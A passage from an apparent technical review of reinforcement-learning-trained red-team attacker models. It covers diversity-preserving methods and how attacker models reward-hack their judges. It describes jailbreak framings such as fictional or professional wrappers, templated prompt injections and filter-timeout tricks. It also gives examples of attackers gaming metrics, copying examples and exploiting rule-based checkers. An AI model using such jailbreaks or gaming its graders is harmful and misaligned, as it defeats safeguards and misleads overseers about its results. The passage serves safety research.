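where $q_k$ is the share of attacks that use strategy $k$. Five equally common strategies give 5. If one has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the result is about 1.5.

Labels can also hide a loss of variety when the categories are broad. In one of Tava's runs, the effective number of categories rose from 2.5 to 3.6 because the attacker used its categories more evenly, but the attacks within each category became much more alike. Tava's labels also came from the same embedding model as the distances, so the two measures are not independent. Reading a few dozen attacks is still a necessary check on any of these numbers.

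### Does controlling token entropy preserve strategies?

Entropy falls as an attacker's outputs become less varied, so an obvious remedy is to keep entropy high. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps each, varying only the entropy control. Each attacker then wrote eight single-turn attacks for every test goal.

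One attacker had no entropy control. Another earned a bonus for entropy, adapted from PISmith:

$$\text{bonus}=\beta(\bar r)\,\bar H\quad\text{when }\bar H<2.0,\text{ and zero otherwise}$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average token entropy and $\bar r$ is the average reward in the batch. The weight $\beta(\bar r)$ is 0.01 when the average reward is at least 0.8, and rises towards a maximum of 0.10 as the reward falls to zero. The bonus covered only the first five tokens of each attack, which largely determine its strategy. This is sensible because a choice among eight strategies would add about 0.4 to the average token entropy over five tokens, but only about 0.02 over a hundred.

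The remaining attacker used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which adds no bonus. It estimates whether the update for each token will raise or lower entropy, then scales one set of updates up and the other down so that their effects on entropy cancel.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
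| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised entropy by more than half and made the wording clearly more varied. Embedding distance rose only slightly, and the success rate fell by about ten points. OPEFO kept entropy stable without reducing success, but it changed little else. Its scaling factor stayed within about 12% of neutral, so the method detected little imbalance to correct.

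Bullwinkel and colleagues then read samples of the attacks. The attacker without entropy control and the one with OPEFO almost always presented the request as part of a work of fiction and varied only the phrasing. The attacker with the bonus used a wider range of settings, including professional ones, but its strategies had improved less than the numbers had, because it still placed every request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario.

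When Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the maximum weight of the bonus from 0.10 to 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the attack reward, entropy rose sharply, and the attacker wrote incoherent text. The range of usable weights is therefore narrow, and even within it the attacker kept its basic strategy.

The experiment had one attacker per setting, so chance differences between runs could account for the small change from 0.30 to 0.34. Counting labelled strategies would also have given firmer evidence than reading samples. Still, the result is consistent with the reward's structure. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that GRPO rewards whichever framing works reliably and gives the attacker no gradient towards the alternatives. An entropy bonus encourages randomness in general, which an attacker can increase more easily by rewording than by finding a new strategy that works.

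### Stable entropy with responses that ignore the input

Entropy can also stay steady while a model stops adapting to its input. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agents that reason over several turns, calls this template collapse. The agent's reasoning still varies between samples, but it is generic enough to fit any task.

The explanation lies in how the total variety of responses divides up. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the response, then

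$$H(Z)=H(Z\mid X)+I(X;Z)$$

An entropy curve reflects $H(Z\mid X)$, the entropy of responses to a given input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information the response gives about the input. It can fall to zero while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays level.

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it from the training batch:

1. Take a batch with $P$ different inputs and a response to each.
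2. Calculate how probable each response would be if the model had received each of the other inputs.
3. Check how often a response is most probable under its own input.

If the responses ignore their inputs, the third step succeeds only by chance, at a rate of $1/P$. With 64 inputs, chance is 1.56%. A related score compares the log-probability of each response $z_i$ under its own input $x_i$ with its log-probability under the batch as a whole:

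$$\hat I=\operatorname*{mean}_i\Big[\log p(z_i\mid x_i)-\log\Big(\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(z_i\mid x_j)\Big)\Big]$$

This is zero when every input makes the response equally likely. It can reach at most $\ln P$, or 4.16 for 64 inputs.

Across planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding tasks, mutual information tracked final performance far more closely than entropy did. *RAGEN-2* traces the collapse to inputs whose attempts all earn similar rewards. These inputs give a weak task gradient, so regularization terms that don't depend on the input, such as a KL penalty, dominate the update and erase the differences between responses. Training at each step on the inputs with the most varied rewards improved performance and increased how much the agents' responses depended on the input.

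A team would need to adapt the measure before using it on an attacker. An attack normally mentions its goal, so even if the attacker used one template for 64 goals, each attack would be easy to match to its goal and the score would look healthy. Replacing the goal's wording with a placeholder before the comparison would largely remove that clue. A low score would then mean that the attacker treats every goal alike, but not necessarily that it has only one strategy, because an attacker that picked at random among ten strategies for every goal would also score low. Mutual information therefore complements strategy labels but can't replace them.

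### Rewarding attacks that differ in strategy

If the reward causes the narrowing, changing the reward is a more direct remedy than adding randomness. Beutel and colleagues tried this in 2024. Their attacker made five attempts at each goal in sequence, with its earlier attempts in view, and from the second attempt on it earned more for attacks that differed from them. Before measuring the difference, they removed the part of each embedding that identified the goal and kept the rest as a measure of style:

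$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \operatorname{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(a_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(a_T)\big)$$

Here $a_T$ is the current attack, the $a_t$ are the earlier ones, and $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is the embedding without the goal. Because of the maximum, an attack close to any single earlier attempt earns little. They trained each version three times, with these average results on jailbreaks:

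| Version | Success rate | Overall distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Goal-specific reward, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Success here is judged by the general moderation classifier. Goal-specific rewards recovered a good part of the lost variety, and the multi-step reward added more but lowered the success rate somewhat. Results varied a lot between runs, and the 79% figure had a standard deviation of 13 points. The last version was also trained on style distance, so its high score on that measure partly reflects the training. Beutel and colleagues also found that attacks from a competing method, which rewards novelty, looked fairly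 uniform to a human reader despite scores that suggested variety.

Song and colleagues reward varied strategies more directly. During training, a judge model labels the strategies in each attack, and an attack earns more if the rest of its group rarely uses them. In the simplest version, an attack that uses a single strategy earns $-\ln q$, where $q$ is that strategy's share of the group's strategy uses. The reward is 0.69 for a share of one half and 2.30 for a share of one tenth. Another term rewards differences in wording and framing, measured on embeddings with the goal removed.

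Attacks receive either bonus only if they work well enough to meet a threshold. When Song and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, variety rose but the success rate of single attempts fell from 67% to 41%. The test used only 30 goals, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop makes sense because new attacks that fail are easy to find and would then receive the bonuses too.

The evaluation of the finished attacker used a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies, so the attacker could not score well merely by learning the training labels. For the same number of successful attacks, it used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as the strongest comparison attacker, which had trained without a variety reward. Its success rate against the training target stayed about as high. The larger number of distinct strategies is better evidence of new strategies than a rise in embedding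 distance, though the training reward still depends on a fixed list and cannot detect a strategy missing from it.

He, Wang and colleagues avoid a fixed list in *PIPETTE* by breaking attacks down into reusable components and rewarding successful attacks that the components found so far cannot explain. Their hardened targets resisted adaptive attacks well, but the researchers also changed how they trained the targets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the variety reward.

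Variety rewards do not always work. Wen and colleagues' attackers learned to game several of them, and Padmakumar and colleagues had one run collapse after they added a variety reward.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the aim of training. Instead of looking for the attacks with the highest reward, it tries to produce each attack with a probability proportional to a target value. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe attackers of this kind, with the target value

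$$R(a)=p_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\,\text{score}(a)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the attack's probability under the reference model, which keeps attacks readable, and the score is the judge's estimate that the response is harmful. Training minimises

$$\big(\log p(a)+\log Z-\log R(a)\big)^2$$

where $p(a)$ is the attacker's current probability of writing the attack and $Z$ is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a successful attack is already more common than its target value warrants, this loss makes it less common. GRPO without a KL penalty has no such brake.

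For example, suppose two attacks are equally likely under the reference model, but one scores 0.9 and the other 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained attacker should write the better one $e^3$, or about 20, times as often, so the weaker one still appears, but rarely. A smaller $\beta$ makes this ratio larger.

Yun and colleagues' derivation shows that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same ideal solution as a GFlowNet. The GFlowNet's practical advantage must therefore come from the training process. A GFlowNet can keep learning from stored attacks written by an earlier version of the attacker, which helps it retain strategies it no longer uses often.

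Yun and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning four small targets to refuse the attacks each method found, then testing the targets against attacks from all the methods. Targets trained on GFlowNet attacks resisted 91% of attacks on average, compared with 83% for PPO with a novelty reward. But the GFlowNet attackers still concentrated on attacks that were easy to find, and nearly all the examples in the paper were aimed at the same kind of harmful content. The GFlowNet loss can rebalance only the attacks that the attacker has already found.

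### Changing the target as weaknesses are found

Yun and colleagues' own method, Active Attacks, makes the easy discoveries stop paying:

1. Train the attacker for a while and store the attacks that work.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse all the attacks collected so far.
3. Reset the attacker to its original weights and empty its store of training examples.
4. Repeat, keeping the successful attacks from every round in one collection.

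With extra fine-tuning, the GFlowNet attacker's attacks broke targets hardened on ordinary GFlowNet attacks 31.28% of the time. Ordinary GFlowNet attacks broke targets hardened on the new attacks only 0.07% of the time. The fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time, and the variety of attacks levelled off after five rounds.

Yun and colleagues noticed that embedding distance could be high even when attacks concentrated on a few kinds of harm, so they introduced a categorical distance, which assigns each attack to a category of harm and measures how often pairs of attacks fall into different categories. This measures variety in what the attacker asks for rather than how it asks. Their attackers had no assigned goals, so spreading across categories was an achievement, but a team that gives its attacker a varied list of goals already has much of that benefit. The categories also came from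 the same classifier that supplied the reward. The cross-attack result is stronger evidence because it shows that the new attacks reached weaknesses the old ones had left open.

Retraining the target may not be enough to keep the attacker's attacks varied. In Tava's experiment, the attacker's variety after 12 updates was 0.50 of its original value against a fixed target and 0.89 against a co-trained target. After 24 updates the figures were 0.52 and 0.55, so co-training delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. Halving the attacker's learning rate left variety at 0.71, but that attacker also succeeded less often.

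The length of the delay is uncertain because each version ran only once, and the fixed-target and co-trained runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before their settings diverged. Tava's target updates were also small, at about 12 optimization steps each, and Tava never reset the attacker. Active Attacks trains the target on all the attacks found so far and resets the attacker, which may be why the variety of its attacks kept growing for several rounds.

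The method requires permission to fine-tune the target, which rules out many commercial models. It also changes the target during the test, so it finds later attacks against a modified model. A team that wants to assess the original target should rerun all the attacks against it and count the distinct strategies that still succeed.

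## Reward hacking by attacker models: what counts and what has been found

Counting the strategies that still succeed is useful only if the judge correctly identifies successful attacks. Beutel and colleagues (2024) warned that an attacker may be finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. They had some anecdotal evidence that narrow criteria written for each goal reduce the problem, but they called the problem open. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the same warning about the classifiers that many teams use as judges. An attacker can fool these classifiers because they are machine learning models too.

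### A definition for a model whose job is to find flaws

In most reinforcement learning, developers don't want the model to exploit flaws. An attacker model is supposed to exploit flaws in its target, so it is reward hacking only when it exploits the judge, another part of the reward, or the rules of the exercise.

To make this exact, suppose the judge either rewards a rollout or doesn't. Call a rollout a true success if a permitted attack made the target do what the goal describes. Then let

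- $s$ be the share of rollouts that are true successes,
- $t$ be the share of true successes that the judge rewards (its true-positive rate), and
- $f$ be the share of all other rollouts that the judge rewards anyway (its false-positive rate).

Since the judge can now also miss real successes, the earlier formula for the measured success rate becomes

$$R=s\,t+(1-s)\,f$$

Training can increase $R$ by increasing $s$, which is what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when training increases $f$ instead, by making the attacker write more of the failed attacks that this judge wrongly labels as successes. An increase in $t$ is harmless because it means the judge correctly labels more of the real successes. All of this can happen even if the attacker has no concept of a judge, because GRPO reinforces any output that scores above its group's average.

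A useful check for reward hacking in a single rollout is whether the attacker would have earned the same reward against a perfectly behaved target. If so, the reward isn't evidence of a weakness in the target. This check doesn't catch attackers that break the rules of the exercise, because their targets may really fail, but only under conditions that no outside attacker could create.

### What looks like reward hacking but isn't

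| Explanation for a high score | Did the target fail? | What the team has found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | No, or only because the attacker broke the rules | A flaw in the measure, which training has made more common |
| Real but narrow attack | Yes | One weakness, perhaps counted many times |
| Overfitting to one target | Yes | A weakness that other models may not share |
| Drift to an easier goal | Yes, but not in the way the goal asked | A weakness listed under the wrong goal |
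| Honest judge error | No | A flaw in the measure, no more common than before training |

Overfitting can look like reward hacking because the attacks stop working when the target changes. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, the attacker trained against GPT-5-mini rarely succeeded against GPT-4o and never against GPT-5, the larger version of its training target. Its successes were still real, because a program had checked that the agent took the requested action. *GPT-Red*, from OpenAI, treats poor transfer as a good sign in one experiment. Its attacker trained against nine fixed targets, and the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

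Drift is harder to separate from hacking. Because Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak reward averaged a general moderation score with the goal's own criterion, an attack that ignored its goal could still collect half of the success reward. Their attackers mostly took that route:

| What the attacker trained on | Success under the moderation score | Success under the goal's own criterion |
|---|---|---|
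| Moderation score only | 96% | 0% |
| Moderation score plus a reward for novelty | 69% | 1% |
| Both scores, one attempt per goal | 89% | 15% |
| Both scores, several attempts per goal | 79% to 86% | 3% |

If the moderation classifier was right, the target produced unsafe text and the attacker found a real weakness, though usually not the one it had been asked to find. If the classifier was wrong, the attacker was hacking it. The two columns are not enough to tell which happened, so somebody would have to read the responses.

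The same ambiguity appears in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial-services safeguards by researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The researchers distinguish whether a reward reflects a real failure of the safeguards from whether that failure is the one the attacker was trying to cause. They selected 274 rewarded attacks in which the judge's written reasons suggested a different kind of misbehaviour. One author reviewed these and concluded that the attacker had missed its goal in all of them.

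That number shows that a strong judge can make this mistake repeatedly, but it doesn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers selected suspicious cases. As Liu and colleagues point out, a grader's error is also not necessarily evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it. To show that the attacker did, a team would need to find that the error became more common during training.

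Even when no attacker is exploiting it, a detector can produce false negatives as well as false positives. When Padmakumar and colleagues read through attacks that a malware detector had marked as failures, they found that many of the responses contained code. The detector had trouble recognising Python and had no rules for PowerShell. On some other goals, the success rate was zero because the attacker's instructions had left out a detail that the detector required. An attacker can't benefit from these false negatives, but they lower the measured success rate and can partly hide an increase in false positives.

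### Hard cases

**A vague request that yields harmless code.** In an early experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker on one goal at a time and took the reward directly from a detector in garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. One goal was to make the target write malware. Whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why, so the detector checked only whether the response contained code. The attacker learned to ask, in very general terms, for a script with some security purpose, and targets often responded with harmless code.

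This is reward hacking, because a perfectly behaved target would also write an ordinary script when asked. If the team then used these "successes" to harden the target, it would train the target to refuse harmless requests for code.

Some responses are much harder to classify. Padmakumar and colleagues found targets that declined the exact request but supplied related code, or everything except the main malicious part. Such a response gives an attacker real help if the missing part is trivial to write, but the target may have behaved well if that part is difficult. Only a security expert can tell which is the case, and therefore whether the attack deserved its reward.

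Wen and colleagues' attackers wrapped the same fixed template around any goal. This is not reward hacking, even if it is repetitive, because the agent really did carry out the planted instruction, which a well-behaved agent would have ignored. The attackers did what they were rewarded for, and the reward gave no credit for using more than one strategy.

Liu and colleagues list outages, and checks that let everything through when they fail, among the causes of false wins. For example, an attacker might learn to write inputs that make a safety filter time out, so that the response gets through unchecked. This is a serious weakness, and finding it should be rewarded, if the finished product would fail in the same way, but it is reward hacking if only the test setup would. The attack text is the same in both cases, so the team can't classify it without knowing how the test setup differs from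 the product.

### Exploiting a rule-based checker

Padmakumar and colleagues' early attackers exploited the example attacks in some prompts as well as the malware detector. An attacker could learn to repeat the example if nothing penalised this. A copied attack may well work on the target, so this can happen even when the detector is correct. It still counts as reward hacking because the developers wanted new attacks and the reward did not distinguish them from old ones. Padmakumar and colleagues say that hacking happened "sometimes" in these experiments but give no counts for either kind.

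OpenAI's attackers exploited a checking program in much the same way. In one set of tasks in *GPT-Red*, the target had to follow standing instructions from its developer, and a program checked whether it had. One instruction banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program recorded a violation. Whether the target did anything wrong is at least debatable, since the instruction's author probably did not have Chinese characters in mind. *GPT-Red* calls such ambiguous edge cases common tricks of its attackers, again without giving a frequency.

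Liu and colleagues describe an even simpler loophole. In one of their tasks, the attacker must write text containing a particular name or number, and it earns reward if a program that looks for personal data misses that value. Without a check that the value is present, the attacker could earn reward by leaving it out or changing one digit of a phone number, even though a perfect detector would also report nothing. Their reward already includes this check, so they anticipated the shortcut but did not catch an attacker taking it.

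All three examples occur because the judge is a program that checks only a stand-in for the goal. For example, a response can contain code even if the target didn't write malware. Because the program gives the same answer every time, a trick that works once works every time. A program is probably still the safest kind of judge for a goal it can check directly, such as "the agent sent this e-mail to this address".

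### Exploiting the other parts of the reward

An attacker can break the target and hack the reward in the same rollout if the reward has more than one part. Wen and colleagues provide the best-documented example. They added a reward for variety to stop their attackers from repeating one pattern. To measure similarity between attacks, they tried BLEU, embeddings, GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and BERTScore, which matches individual words by meaning. They also tried a combination of two of these measures. Lower scores mean more variety.

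| Variety reward in training | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Model judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Model judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

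Every attacker did well on the measure it trained on, but when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy throughout. The attacker trained on BLEU had changed capitalization and swapped words. The one trained on embeddings had put a different irrelevant question before the usual attack each time, which changed the meaning of the whole text but left the effective part unchanged.

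Comparing the measures would have exposed some of this. The attacker trained on BLEU cut its BLEU score to almost nothing, while its embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. But the attacker trained on embeddings improved on all four measures, so a team comparing them would have concluded that the variety was real.

The last row contains a better clue. Wen and colleagues also scored the bare instructions, before any attacker rewrote them. Their embedding similarity was 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the attacks with the combined reward. The attacks appeared more different from one another than the tasks they were meant to carry out, which is hard to achieve without adding irrelevant material.

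Beutel and colleagues had run into the same trick a year earlier. Their attacker could easily look more varied by adding arbitrary text, which is partly why they introduced a length penalty.

The format bonus that distracted Wen and colleagues' attacker from attacking also counts as reward hacking, even though the format was measured correctly. The error was in the total reward, which rewarded formatting when the developers wanted it only as a means to an end. So a reward can be hackable even if each of its parts is accurate.

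### Doing the target's work, and breaking the rules

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attacker models sometimes answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it. They call this a common failure in multi-turn training but do not give its frequency or say whether it earned reward, so it may have been confusion about the task rather than reward hacking. But they added a rule that sets the score for the attacker's prompt to zero when it looks like an answer, which suggests that the judge had not reliably given such prompts low scores.

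The formula for their main reward shows how the behaviour could pay. A judge model gives the target's response up to ten points each for matching the goal ($a$), for harmful content ($c$) and for detail ($d$), and the reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

Suppose the attacker writes out the harmful material and the target replies with a long, critical discussion of it. If the judge gives full marks for matching the goal and for detail, and none for harm, the reward is $10\times(0+10)/200=0.5$, half the maximum, even though the response did no harm. A careful judge should score such a response low on matching the goal, so the loophole depends on how the judge applies that criterion.

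OpenAI filters out a related problem when it trains GPT-Red on jailbreaks. The system rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. A target that complies may well break its content policy, and a stricter target would have refused, but OpenAI objects that the user learns nothing materially new. Whether such an attack counts as a success therefore depends on the policy's purpose, which a team has to decide before training starts.

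An attacker model has more ways to cheat when its target uses tools. *GPT-Red* notes that an attacker can "reward hack" by editing parts of the rollout that a real adversary could not reach. For example, someone who controls a web page can change its text but can't change how the victim's search tool works. An attacker that rewrites the tool's output format may well fool the target, but the result would be useless as a security finding. In GPT-Red's training, invalid attacks receive zero reward.

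Target models can also hack the reward if they are being trained. During co-training, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the target no reward if it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because this could cause the judge to wrongly score a harmful answer as safe.

### What happened when goals and judges varied

After their experiments with single goals, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on 15 goals at once, using 36,220 different prompts. For each goal, a large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions, and a judge model answered them about the target's response. This time they found no significant examples of reward hacking. They suggest that the detailed prompts and varied judging criteria prevented it. This is plausible because a shortcut that earns reward on one goal's questions will often earn none on the others.

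The success rates fit that account. On the training goals, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. A larger judge produced those scores, but it used the same questions as in training, so any flaws in the questions could have affected its scores too. A more convincing test used six new goals and garak's detectors, which were not used in training. Success rose from 21% to 29%, and an attacker trained against a different target reached 38%. An attacker that had only learned to satisfy a judge model would have been unlikely to improve on this test.

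Still, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Malware was now a held-out goal, so the attacker never received reward from the detector it had exploited before. The new prompts also contained no finished attack to copy. With both known loopholes gone, the later experiment might have shown little hacking even with a single goal.

Other teams have looked for hacking and reported little of it. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains attackers to hold multi-turn conversations, describes reward hacking as a basic difficulty of learning from imperfect judges. To show that the attacks are real, it uses a separate judge model at test time and human raters, who largely agreed with the automatic scores. The human ratings are stronger evidence because two language models can easily share a blind spot. Nasr and colleagues went further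 and checked every attack in their experiments by hand to make sure that none had exploited the scoring.

So reward hacking is not inevitable, but nobody has measured how common it is. Most reports give examples without counts, and teams that never read the attacks their models generate have no examples to report.

### Why well-defended targets invite it

A judge that is right 95% of the time sounds reliable, and against an easy target it is. Against a strong one, most of the successes it reports can be false. Suppose that 2% of attacks truly succeed, and that the judge rewards 95% of true successes and 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 attacks, 200 succeed, and the judge rewards 190 of them. It also rewards 5% of the 9,800 failures, which is 490. The share of rewarded attacks that are real is

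$$\frac{s\,t}{s\,t+(1-s)\,f}=\frac{190}{190+490}\approx 28\%$$

The same judge gives very different results as the target gets stronger:

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Rewarded attacks that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 86% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 9% |

In an extreme case, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on prompt injections that people had written for an earlier contest. The grader counted only one success, and human review showed that it was a mistake. No attacker model had trained against that grader, so the error was not reward hacking. It does show that a handful of successes against a strong target is weak evidence until someone has read them.

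False rewards can mislead the attacker when the judge wrongly rewards some kinds of failed attack more often than others, as with the requests for harmless code. If the judge's mistakes were spread randomly across failed attacks, attacks that truly worked more often would still earn more on average. Training would be noisier and slower but would still move the attacker toward attacks that work.

Suppose one style of attack never works but fools the judge 30% of the time. An honest style with a true success rate of $s$ earns, on average,

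$$0.95\,s+0.05\,(1-s)=0.05+0.9\,s$$

Against a weak target, where the honest style works 60% of the time, it earns a reward of 0.59, and training favours it over the trick. Once the developers have hardened the target and the honest style works only 2% of the time, it earns 0.068, less than a quarter of what the trick earns. Hardening the target reduces the reward for real attacks but not for fooling the judge, so the trick earns more once the true success rate drops below about 28%.

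GRPO makes this worse, because a lone rewarded attack in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it deserved the reward. With a perfect judge and a true success rate of 2%, about 15% of groups contain a rewarded attack. With the imperfect judge, 43% do, so the attacker gets more training signal, but most of it comes from undeserved rewards.

A loophole also has to appear during training before the attacker can learn it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often a judge that grades answers to questions accepts various worthless answers before training begins. In its set-up, the model initially writes a given kind of worthless answer about 4% of the time, and the judge accepts it about 10% of the time. That produces about one false reward per 250 responses, or about one per training step.

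In an attacker run with 64 rollouts per step, the same loophole would earn reward about once every four steps. If real attacks break the target 0.1% of the time, one would succeed about once every sixteen steps. The attacker would probably find the loophole first, and each reward would make it more likely to try the loophole again.

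## How reward hacking shows in training logs, and how to confirm it

The reward curve alone can't reveal hacking, because the measured success rate, $R=st+(1-s)f$, can rise by the same amount whether the true success rate $s$ or the judge's false-positive rate $f$ has gone up. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of true successes ($t$) and wrongly rewards 5% of failures ($f$), and the measured rate is 20%, which means the true rate is 17%. The measured rate would rise to 60% if the true rate rose to 61%, but also if the true rate stayed at 17% and the attacker learned to fool the judge, raising $f$ to 53%.

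The noise in the reward curve doesn't help detect hacking, because the variance of yes-or-no scores depends only on the mean reward $R$. The advantages and the loss are computed from the same scores, so they don't help either. To detect hacking, a team needs something besides total reward, such as a second score, the separate reward components or the attacks themselves.

Most measurements of how reward hacking develops come from models trained to write code or answer questions, so they are only a rough guide for models trained to attack other language models.

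### Training reward parts from an independent score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration of reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate it, then trained language models to score well on the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

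With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The score is back where it started at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this fit, a run whose true score peaks at step 200 would lose all its gains by about step 540. Nobody can estimate that peak from the proxy curve alone, because fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores.

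*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. A true score that only levels off would not meet that definition, but it is already a warning sign for an attacker.

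More recent experiments use language models as judges, as attacker training usually does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in the reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, so they could log the reward with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the flaw, and the total reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off.

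In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions without planting a flaw for it to exploit. During training, a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger judges scored the same answers, but its scores were not used in training. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

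They also measured the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejected:

$$E_t=\frac{\text{new credits at checkpoint }t\text{ that every panel judge rejects}}{\text{all new credits at checkpoint }t}$$

A credit is new if the training judge didn't give it at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Some rejected credit is normal because borderline answers are the most likely to change from one checkpoint to the next, so the trend in this share is more informative than its level.

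On medical questions, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked on an outside benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

**A stricter second judge can widen the gap between the judges without any reward hacking.** Suppose the training judge is the one in the opening example, and a second judge recognises only 60% of true successes but never rewards a failure. If the true success rate rises from 10% to 60%, the training judge's figure rises from 14% to 59% and the second judge's from 6% to 36%. The gap grows from 8 points to 23, even though the attacker has not learned to fool either judge. A better number to plot is the share of the training judge's successes that the second judge confirms. If the judges'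 errors are independent, this share rises from 41% to 58%. If the attacker were learning to fool the training judge, this share would normally fall.

### One component rises while others stall

A total score can hide a drop in one component behind a rise in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a judge model score each attack prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the goal, for use of the assigned strategy and for fluency. If a team logs these scores separately, it can see when fluency is rising and faithfulness is not, which suggests that the attacks read well but are drifting from their goals.

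In Mahmoud and colleagues' training, about 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

**One part of the reward can rise first without reward hacking, because it is easier to learn.** *David vs. Goliath* combines a yes-or-no check that the target's environment changed as intended with a judge's score for how coherent the attack is. The coherence score was added because real successes are rare at first, so it is supposed to rise before the success rate. Removing the coherence score lowered success on the hardest held-out tasks from 67.0% to 58.5%.

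Comparing attacks on the same goal can show whether a helper score of this kind is still useful. If attacks with higher coherence scores succeed more often, the score is guiding the attacker towards attacks that work. If they don't, and coherence keeps rising while success stays flat, the attacker is probably just learning to produce what the judge scores highly. The comparison needs some successes, so it may be impossible early in a run.

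### A sudden jump

Reward can jump because a trick can spread for many updates while it is still too rare to notice. Suppose a trick appears in 0.1% of attacks and each update makes it 10% more common. It takes about 41 updates to reach 5% of attacks, but only another 24 to reach 50%. For most of those first 41 updates, a batch of 64 attacks will usually contain no example of it.

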